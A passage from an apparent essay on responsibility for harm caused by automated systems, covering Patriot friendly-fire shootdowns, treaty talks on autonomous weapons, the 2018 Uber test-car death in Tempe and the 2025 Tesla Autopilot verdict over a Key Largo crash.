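One reply to Sparrow is that commanders know they are taking a risk. An officer who orders an artillery barrage cannot tell where each shell will land but is still responsible for firing it. Sparrow rejected this comparison because a shell does not choose its target. His opponents can answer that the officer's responsibility depends on knowing how often the weapon goes wrong and in what conditions. This reply works only if somebody has measured the error rate and told the officer. Patriot's commanders may not have had that information before the Tornado's loss.

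Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. The officer would then have a strong reason to ask awkward questions before deployment, such as what happens when an aircraft's IFF fails. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If the officer had done everything reasonable and the weapon still killed the wrong people, punishing the officer would resemble strict liability more than a judgement about guilt.

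Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that responsibility is shared along the chain of command, including by the officers who set the conditions in which a weapon operates. The Royal Air Force inquiry supports this view, as it identified eight contributory factors. But each person's share may be too small to justify any penalty, in which case no one is punished.

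This difficulty is much older than autonomous weapons. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials in a large organisation contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it. If that explains what happened after the Patriot deaths, the ordinary remedy is to give named people clear duties, such as making sure that test results reach the crews, and to keep records of what they knew. That remedy would not help with a machine like the one Sparrow imagined, whose behaviour nobody could have foreseen however well the organisation worked.

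Another reply is that some gaps in responsibility are acceptable. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. Society sets a standard of reliability for bridges, and if a bridge that meets the standard still collapses, there may be nobody to blame. They thought some autonomous weapons could meet such a standard.

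Patriot would have trouble passing their test, even though it stopped nine missiles. It protected ground troops but exposed aircrews to the risk of misclassification. Narrower criteria and better routes would have avoided some of that risk without obviously putting the troops in more danger.

John Danaher went further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some decisions force people to do something terrible whatever they choose, and that handing such decisions to a machine can spare them the burden. The idea has some appeal for a Patriot crew, who had a minute to decide whether to risk killing allies or risk letting a missile hit their own unit. It is less attractive if it also lets the people who had years to improve the software escape responsibility.

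### The wish to punish and four kinds of gap

Danaher had earlier argued, in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), that people strongly want to punish someone for serious harm. When a robot causes the harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment, a mismatch he called the retribution gap. The gap would remain even if philosophers agreed that nobody was to blame, and he worried that it would lead people to punish scapegoats or lose confidence in the law.

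The evidence from Patriot is mixed. The proposed reprimand could be an example of scapegoating. But White's father told The Washington Post, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible." He was a former combat pilot, and his response alone does not show how the public would react to a civilian's death.

Blame and punishment are also only part of what people want after a death. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

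| Gap | What is missing | In the Patriot cases |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Investigators cleared the Tornado's attackers, but others had known of the misclassification |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their own part to others | Crews could describe what they saw but probably not why the computer had mislabelled it |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain decisions to citizens | Britain published a summary of its inquiry; the American summary on the F/A-18 took 20 months and did not explain the error |
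| Active responsibility | People who know and carry out their duty to prevent harm | Nobody made sure that the test results changed the crews' training |

These gaps need different remedies. Publishing a full technical report would help with public accountability but would not make anyone culpable. Reprimanding the tactical director might have satisfied a wish for punishment without improving the crews' poor training. Active responsibility probably matters most for preventing another accident.

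### What meaningful human control would have required

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to turn meaningful human control into a precise standard with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

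A Patriot crew had two main aims: to destroy missiles aimed at their side and to spare allied aircraft. The behavior of the battery that shot down the Tornado matched these aims poorly. Its computer responded to a steep enough descent and a missing radio reply, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could show both. The F/A-18 case was worse, because the battery launched missiles in response to an order that the tactical director meant only to prepare it.

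Tracing is harder to assess. The crews had the authority to fire, but their training had not prepared them for the computer's mistakes. The people who ran the tests understood those mistakes but were not in the control station. Commanders would meet the condition if they knew about the test results and deployed the batteries anyway, but Hawley's account leaves it unclear how far up the chain of command the results were reported. It seems that no one had both the knowledge and the authority, in which case nobody fully met the condition.

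On this view, having a person approve every shot is not enough. The crew that fired on the Tornado already had the final decision, but this made little difference because everything they saw came from the same faulty classification. The Defense Science Board's call for more operator control would help only if operators also had better information and more time. Narrower criteria would have made Patriot track human reasons better, even without another human approval step.

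### Command responsibility and state responsibility

International criminal law can hold superiors responsible for crimes they did not commit themselves. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

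This doctrine does not apply well to autonomous weapons, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. It does not fit the Patriot crews either, since war crimes generally require intent and the crews made an honest mistake. A commander can still be directly guilty, for example by deliberately using a weapon against a town while knowing that it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Guilt is harder to determine when a commander was careless about a weapon's faults but did not intend the deaths it caused.

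It is easier to hold a state responsible than an individual, because nobody has to prove that a particular soldier was guilty. The Hague Convention of 1907 makes a state responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation, where appropriate, if it violates the rules of war. But the state must still have broken those rules, which exist mainly to protect civilians and enemies who are no longer fighting. A mistaken attack on an ally's aircraft may not violate them. Governments also usually bring these claims against each other, so a victim's family depends on its own government to pursue one.

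### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. In 2019 its members endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. They have not agreed on binding rules to implement this principle.

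Support for such rules grew in 2026. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October for the CCW to start negotiating an instrument. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Løvold also cites a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, but an Ipsos poll in 28 countries also found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons.

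A few weeks later, the CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva for its Seventh Review Conference. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted a draft within a year. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal.

The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Delegates gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument and left open whether it would be binding.

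Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In 2021, it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and limiting where, when and against which targets armies may use the rest.

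That proposal would probably restrict a weapon like Patriot rather than ban it, because Patriot fires at missiles and aircraft. JURIST cites a UN definition of autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Patriot in automatic mode comes close to this, although an operator can still intervene. A treaty's drafters would have to decide whether the ability to intervene is enough when the operator has a minute to do so.

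Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of the treaty's supporters. JURIST describes that count as including states that are only open to negotiating a treaty. Ninety-eight states would be a clear majority of the members, but any one of the others could still block a binding protocol when the experts finish their draft.

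## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), hers was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. Companies employ safety drivers to sit in test vehicles and take over if the driving system fails. A safety driver may have only a few seconds to react, possibly after months of uneventful trips, compared with about a minute for a Patriot crew to catch its computer's mistake.

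The car was a Volvo SUV in which Uber had installed its own automated driving system. The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit, when its radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then misclassified her and wrongly predicted her path.

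The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its type. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it ignored the object's earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
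| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

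Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. Her earlier positions were the best evidence of where she was going, but each time the software relabelled her, it did not use them. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Classifying her correctly might still not have been enough, because Uber had not included crossing the road among the possible goals of pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only if it kept tracking someone as a pedestrian. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers, since its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and it trained its safety drivers to look out for people crossing.

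The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, so that it could check the danger or the safety driver could take over. Uber was worried that false detections would make the car brake or swerve violently. But the car did not alert the safety driver when the second began. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact and began a plan to slow down gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

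Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved Herzberg, but predicting her path a few seconds earlier would have. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from her and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Uber allowed its software to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation, constant braking at that rate would have cut the impact speed to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 metres per second (18 mph). But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided her.

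The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to handle commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, reached a similar result on a closed course with a real car and a dummy.

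Before the crash, Uber had turned off Volvo's safety functions and relied instead on human vigilance, the weakest protection. By December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's functions on.

### What the safety driver was doing

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB describes Uber's system as intended for Level 4, while the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classes the car as Level 3. Neither level requires a human to watch the road. But this was a test, so Vasquez had to watch the road constantly, as the driver of a Level 2 car must. Uber told its safety drivers to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and their foot above the brake pedal.

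Video from inside the car shows that the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB found she had put her phone. The NTSB also found that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

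*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, so an instant response would not have been necessary. Vasquez could therefore probably have prevented the death, but only by watching the road, because the alarm came far too late.

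What the safety driver was looking at is still disputed. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers recorded problems, but according to its data she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they are right, Uber's messages helped distract her. She pleaded guilty, so this account was never tested at trial.

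### Why safety drivers stop watching

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. The NTSB cites research that found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, and Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers monitored an automated system in a simulated cockpit while doing two other tasks. They missed far more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But they did well when monitoring was their only task, so the number of tasks a supervisor has may greatly affect how well they notice failures.

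Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB objected that the safety driver now had more to do and nobody to notice dangers the driver missed. A second person in the car would probably also have stopped Vasquez from watching television.

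These findings explain wandering attention better than they explain a decision to stream a show for the whole trip, because the volunteers were presumably trying to do their tasks. But the NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. That is plausible, since few people would start a show in a car they had often seen fail.

Uber also had evidence that its phone ban was not working. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 safety drivers breaking the ban, fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. The true number of violators was probably higher, because managers seldom checked the video from inside the cars, usually only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

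The division that ran the tests employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did the safety manager's job without experience in safety management.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine.

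When Uber resumed testing that December, it limited its cars to 25 mph and went back to having two people in each. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds. This kind of monitoring also matters for driver assistance in consumer cars.

### One person charged

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Uber had been negligent or its car defective.

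Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019 its county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

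Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty the following month, the Canadian radio station CKOM reported. According to the Phoenix New Times, her lawyers later asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury, which they said had not heard critical information.

On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. According to NHPR, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

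In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness requires that the person knew of the risk and disregarded it. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant caused a death, so the plea avoided an argument about how much Vasquez and Uber each contributed to Herzberg's death.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

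The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that an operator with little control over a failure can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

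The result in Tempe looks much like this. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although the NTSB also criticised Uber's software, staffing and management. She had no say in whether the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, whether Volvo's braking was on or whether a colleague sat beside her, and she may not have known about all of these choices. Those choices left her as almost the only protection for a pedestrian the software had misclassified.

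But Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition allows. The steering and brakes worked, she had a clear view, and she knew that Uber banned phones. An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. The tactical director in the Patriot case, who by one account did not realise that an order to prepare would fire a missile, fits the definition better. A safety driver who had watched the road conscientiously for hours and then looked away for three seconds would also fit it better.

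Vasquez is still to blame even if her lapse was predictable. The police can predict that some people will drive drunk on a Saturday night, and each of those drivers is still at fault. The predictability matters more for judging Uber, which knew that safety drivers were using their phones and kept relying on them. Blaming Uber does not require blaming Vasquez any less, since two parties can each be seriously at fault for the same death. The unfairness is mainly that she alone faced punishment. The remedy would be to hold the company to account as well, which is harder than prosecuting a driver.

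### Why the case against Uber was harder

To convict someone of negligent homicide in Arizona, a prosecutor must prove a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. Video and phone records gave prosecutors strong evidence of this against Vasquez. At Uber, different people may have decided how to track objects, when to brake and how many people to put in a car.

Some of these decisions were defensible on their own. Braking hard for a false alarm is dangerous, and the radar problem was real. The NTSB accepted that a short pause before braking may be reasonable in a system under development. The danger came largely from combining the decisions, because each removed a protection that might have made up for the others. As in an army, this creates a problem of many hands, because proving that any one engineer or manager was grossly careless would mean showing that this person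 knew, or should have known, how little protection was left.

Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, describe similar obstacles to prosecuting the makers of robots. Prosecutors must show who caused the harm and what standard of care applied, which requires knowing what engineers could have done better. When a robot uses machine learning, they must also consider how far its programmers could have foreseen what it would do. That question mattered less in Tempe because people had chosen the rules behind the software's errors, and the NTSB could reconstruct those errors almost step by step. The case showed little sign of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, yet prosecutors charged only the person in the car.

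Charging the company does not fully solve the problem. Under Arizona law, prosecutors could generally have convicted Uber of a felony only by showing that it failed in a specific legal duty, or that its directors or a senior manager committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime. Arizona imposed very few such duties on companies testing self-driving cars, and did not require them to apply for permission when a person was in the car.

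### Proposals for corporate criminal liability

One approach is to make companies guilty of their employees' crimes, as American federal courts already do when the crime is committed at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. But applying that rule to Tempe would make Uber's guilt depend on Vasquez's, although the most serious complaints against Uber concern decisions that other people made. The benefit requirement would also be hard to meet, because Uber gained nothing from Vasquez streaming a television show at work.

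Another approach is to judge how the company was run. Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior managers' failures must be a substantial part of that breach, but prosecutors need not prove any one manager guilty of manslaughter. Australia's federal criminal code goes further and lets a company's culture count as evidence of its fault. Laws like these suit Tempe better because they target the kinds of failure the NTSB found. Prosecutors would still have to prove that Uber's management was grossly bad, which is more than the NTSB had to show.

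Other proposals attribute the robot's conduct to the company. Thomas Weigend, whose argument Gless and Whalen-Bridge summarise, extends the reasons for holding companies liable for their employees' conduct to robots. He would limit liability to cases in which people acting for the company were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposed in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that the law treat software as an employee if a company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be liable as if a human employee had caused the harm.

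Diamantis's proposal suggests comparing the Tempe car to a human chauffeur who saw Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, kept changing their mind about what she was and never braked. A court might well find such driving grossly careless. The comparison is less helpful for offences that require knowledge or intent, because it is unclear what it would mean for software to have either. Weigend's version avoids much of this difficulty by requiring human negligence, but prosecutors would again have to find that negligence among many employees.

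Critics object that a company cannot go to prison, so its shareholders pay the fine and its employees may lose their jobs, though most of them did nothing wrong. Civil damages have the same drawback, but they at least compensate the victim. Companies also face other penalties. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, which probably hurt the company more than many fines would have.

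Prosecutions could also make accidents harder to investigate. The NTSB's reconstruction depended on data that Uber handed over, including a playback of what the sensors detected. A company that expected criminal charges might share less and let its lawyers handle the investigators' questions. Courts can order it to produce records, but investigators also need engineers to explain them.

Another objection is that harsh penalties could discourage useful machines. Gless and Whalen-Bridge argue that standards of care should take account of a robot's benefits, such as fewer traffic accidents once automated driving is ready. They think it might be reasonable to treat exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable robot as criminally negligent when such robots first appear, but in the long run they prefer strict licensing and compensation that does not depend on proving an individual's negligence.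 This is a good argument against punishing a company merely for selling a robot that learns, but a much weaker defence of testing at 45 mph with one poorly supervised safety driver. Uber could have kept developing its system with two people in the car, as it later did.

Licensing would also help with failures like Uber's. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and to include a plan for managing crashes and inattentive safety drivers. After the Tempe crash, Pennsylvania asked companies testing above 25 mph to put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone safety driver extra training. The scheme was voluntary, though all six companies testing there joined. A compulsory version would protect pedestrians before anyone was hurt and make prosecution easier, because breaking a specific staffing rule is simpler to prove than gross carelessness spread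 across a large company.

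## The Tesla Autopilot verdict over a death in Key Largo

Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to supervise its test car and told her how to do it, whereas people who buy a car with driver assistance take on much the same work without training. After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the young couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

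In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and Tesla owed about $243 million. Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, but the plaintiff in that case was a driver who had been drinking.

### Eleven seconds of clear road

The most detailed public account of the crash is in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The crash happened on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road that is mostly unlit and where people often walk and park. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on such roads. McGee, the driver, overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash,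 the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

While McGee felt around for his phone, the car's software detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert.

McGee accepted that a driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. By a rough calculation, a driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked hard would have needed about 320 feet to stop, so McGee could have looked down for seven seconds after the junction came into view and still stopped in time.

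### What the victims had to prove

McGee settled with the victims separately. Angulo and Benavides's estate made four claims against Tesla, and Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two in June 2025. The claim of defective manufacture failed because there was no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The claim of negligent misrepresentation failed because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla told them. The two remaining claims, defective design and failure to warn, were both for strict liability.

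Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. Advertising matters more under the first test because it shapes what people expect, while the second depends more on engineering.

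Neither test requires the safest possible product. Under a Florida statute, juries must also consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture, so a 2019 car does not have to match a 2025 one. The victims also had to prove that a defect was a substantial factor in causing the crash, though not necessarily the main one.

### A road outside Autopilot's limits

The Model S owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. But Tesla let drivers activate it on roads like Card Sound Road.

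Two years before the Key Largo crash, the NTSB responded to a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash by recommending that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not reply. By 2019, General Motors was using geofencing, which limits a feature to mapped roads, for the Super Cruise system on one of its Cadillacs.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) responded that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and that only the Cadillac with Super Cruise had a geofence. Tesla argued that General Motors had to choose the roads in advance because Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, whereas Autopilot followed lane markings and required hands on the wheel. It added that industry guidance left drivers to decide where to use such systems.

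The Cadillac is good evidence that a geofence was possible, but weaker evidence that every car without one was unreasonably dangerous, since that would include nearly the whole industry's cars. The victims also had to deal with their own experts' concession that a geofence would not have stopped McGee from speeding or reaching for his phone. They argued that a driver who has to steer is more likely to keep looking at the road.

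### Twenty-three lockouts in three months

Autopilot checked whether a driver was paying attention by detecting hands on the steering wheel. If the driver ignored enough warnings, it locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had triggered 23 lockouts, many less than ten minutes apart. He had found that he could often clear one by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On his last trip he had had one lockout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another lockout. Tesla had recorded all this but had not retrained him or significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

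The strongest evidence against Tesla is its record of lapses by the driver, McGee. By 2019, it was already well known that people who supervise automation have such lapses. Alan Moore, an expert witness for the victims, proposed suspending Autosteer for a week after three lockouts. McGee's record would have triggered that suspension repeatedly.

Tesla replied that its monitoring had nothing to correct because McGee's hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. But checking for hands on the wheel was inadequate, because a driver can hold it while looking at the floor. Tesla said only four cars on sale in 2019 used a camera to monitor the driver. The technology was uncommon but available, since Uber had put such cameras in its test cars by December 2018.

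The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla responded with a recall in December 2023. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the victims, thought the recall's new rules would "probably" have suspended McGee from using Autopilot on or before the day of the crash. Tesla still did not limit Autopilot to suitable roads after the recall, and NHTSA opened another investigation after noting 20 more crashes.

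### The name, the advertising and the warnings

NHTSA also called the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests the driver is not in control. Tesla had stated in a commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the car's radar would let it brake for anything dense in its path, even an alien spaceship.

This evidence helps show what an ordinary consumer might expect. It does less to explain the crash, because there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. Tesla similarly argues that nobody has proved that all the buyers suing it over its "self-driving" advertising saw the statement in question, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

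Tesla had surveyed drivers in Germany about the name Autopilot, and 47 of 675 (7%) thought that the car could drive itself. Even 7% of a large fleet is many drivers who may stop watching the road.

McGee knew that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. These beliefs are compatible, since people often accept that a task is theirs while counting on someone else to catch their mistakes.

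In Florida, a manufacturer does not have to warn people about a danger that is obvious or that they already know about. Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows the danger of looking away from the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision was obvious, and she left that to the jury.

She also found that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to hold the wheel without mentioning injury or death. The manual mentioned death, but McGee never read it. Not reading the manual would normally defeat a claim for failure to warn, since better wording makes no difference to someone who does not read it. The claim survived because the manual was on the car's touchscreen, and a jury could decide that Tesla had made it too hard to find.

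### The dispute over the crash data

The jury also heard that Tesla had mishandled the car's recordings of the crash. In a Bloomberg podcast, whose transcript Tesla filed with its motion, Cummings said that Tesla had tried to cover up data that a forensics specialist then recovered. She believed this was why the jury awarded punitive damages. Tesla called the subject a sideshow and pointed out that, before the trial, Bloom had rejected the claim of bad faith and found that the victims' case had not suffered. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data, which would be a much harsher view of Tesla's conduct than she took before the trial.

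According to Cummings, the recovered data showed that the software registered the end of the road several seconds ahead but still marked the land beyond as drivable. Tesla said that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. On that account, no working safety function failed, because the function was experimental and Tesla did not yet trust it enough to use it.

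### Tesla's defence

Tesla argued that McGee's driving explains the crash without any defect in the car. McGee drove this road every week and had stopped at this junction dozens of times, always by pressing the brake himself. That night he was speeding in the dark and looking at the floor. Raising his speed from 45 to 62 mph almost doubled the energy of the collision. His foot was on the accelerator throughout, so the car was responding to his input. He told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, and he later agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

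Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. Emergency braking systems at the time were designed to detect the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and the Tahoe was parked side-on beyond the end of the road. A car that braked for objects outside its lane would also brake for false alarms, and the car behind might hit it. In its opening statement, Tesla challenged the victims to name a car that would have stopped, and it says they never tried.

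The experts' evidence on causation was also open to challenge. Moore conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say what McGee would have done without it.

Finally, Tesla argued that even a seatbelt may encourage some people to drive recklessly. If manufacturers have to pay whenever that happens, it warned, they may leave out features that would save a much larger number of careful drivers.

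The argument about braking is very strong, because it is hard to call a car defective for lacking something that no car had. The argument about the accelerator is weaker than it looks, because both sides agreed that McGee never pressed the pedal more than a fifth of the way down and that Autopilot stays on when the pedal is pressed that far. In a Texas crash, by contrast, a driver pressed the pedal all the way down and hit a family's home, killing a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

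If Tesla is right that McGee's foot disabled the braking, its design let the car steer itself at 62 mph while unable to brake for obstacles. Automatic steering makes it easier for a driver to look away, which is when automatic braking is most needed. The only notice McGee got that the car would steer but not brake was a dashboard message a minute earlier.

The warning about incentives also applies less to some of the victims' proposals than to others. Requiring better emergency braking might discourage companies from offering it at all, but suspending a driver from Autopilot after repeated lockouts would have required no new sensor, because Tesla was already recording them.

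### Working out the bill

The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's death. This was more than the $109 million that they had asked for. Tesla owes only its own share of these compensatory damages:

$129 million × 0.33 = $42.6 million

The other $86.4 million corresponds to McGee's share, and the victims cannot collect it from Tesla. They have whatever he paid in his settlement.

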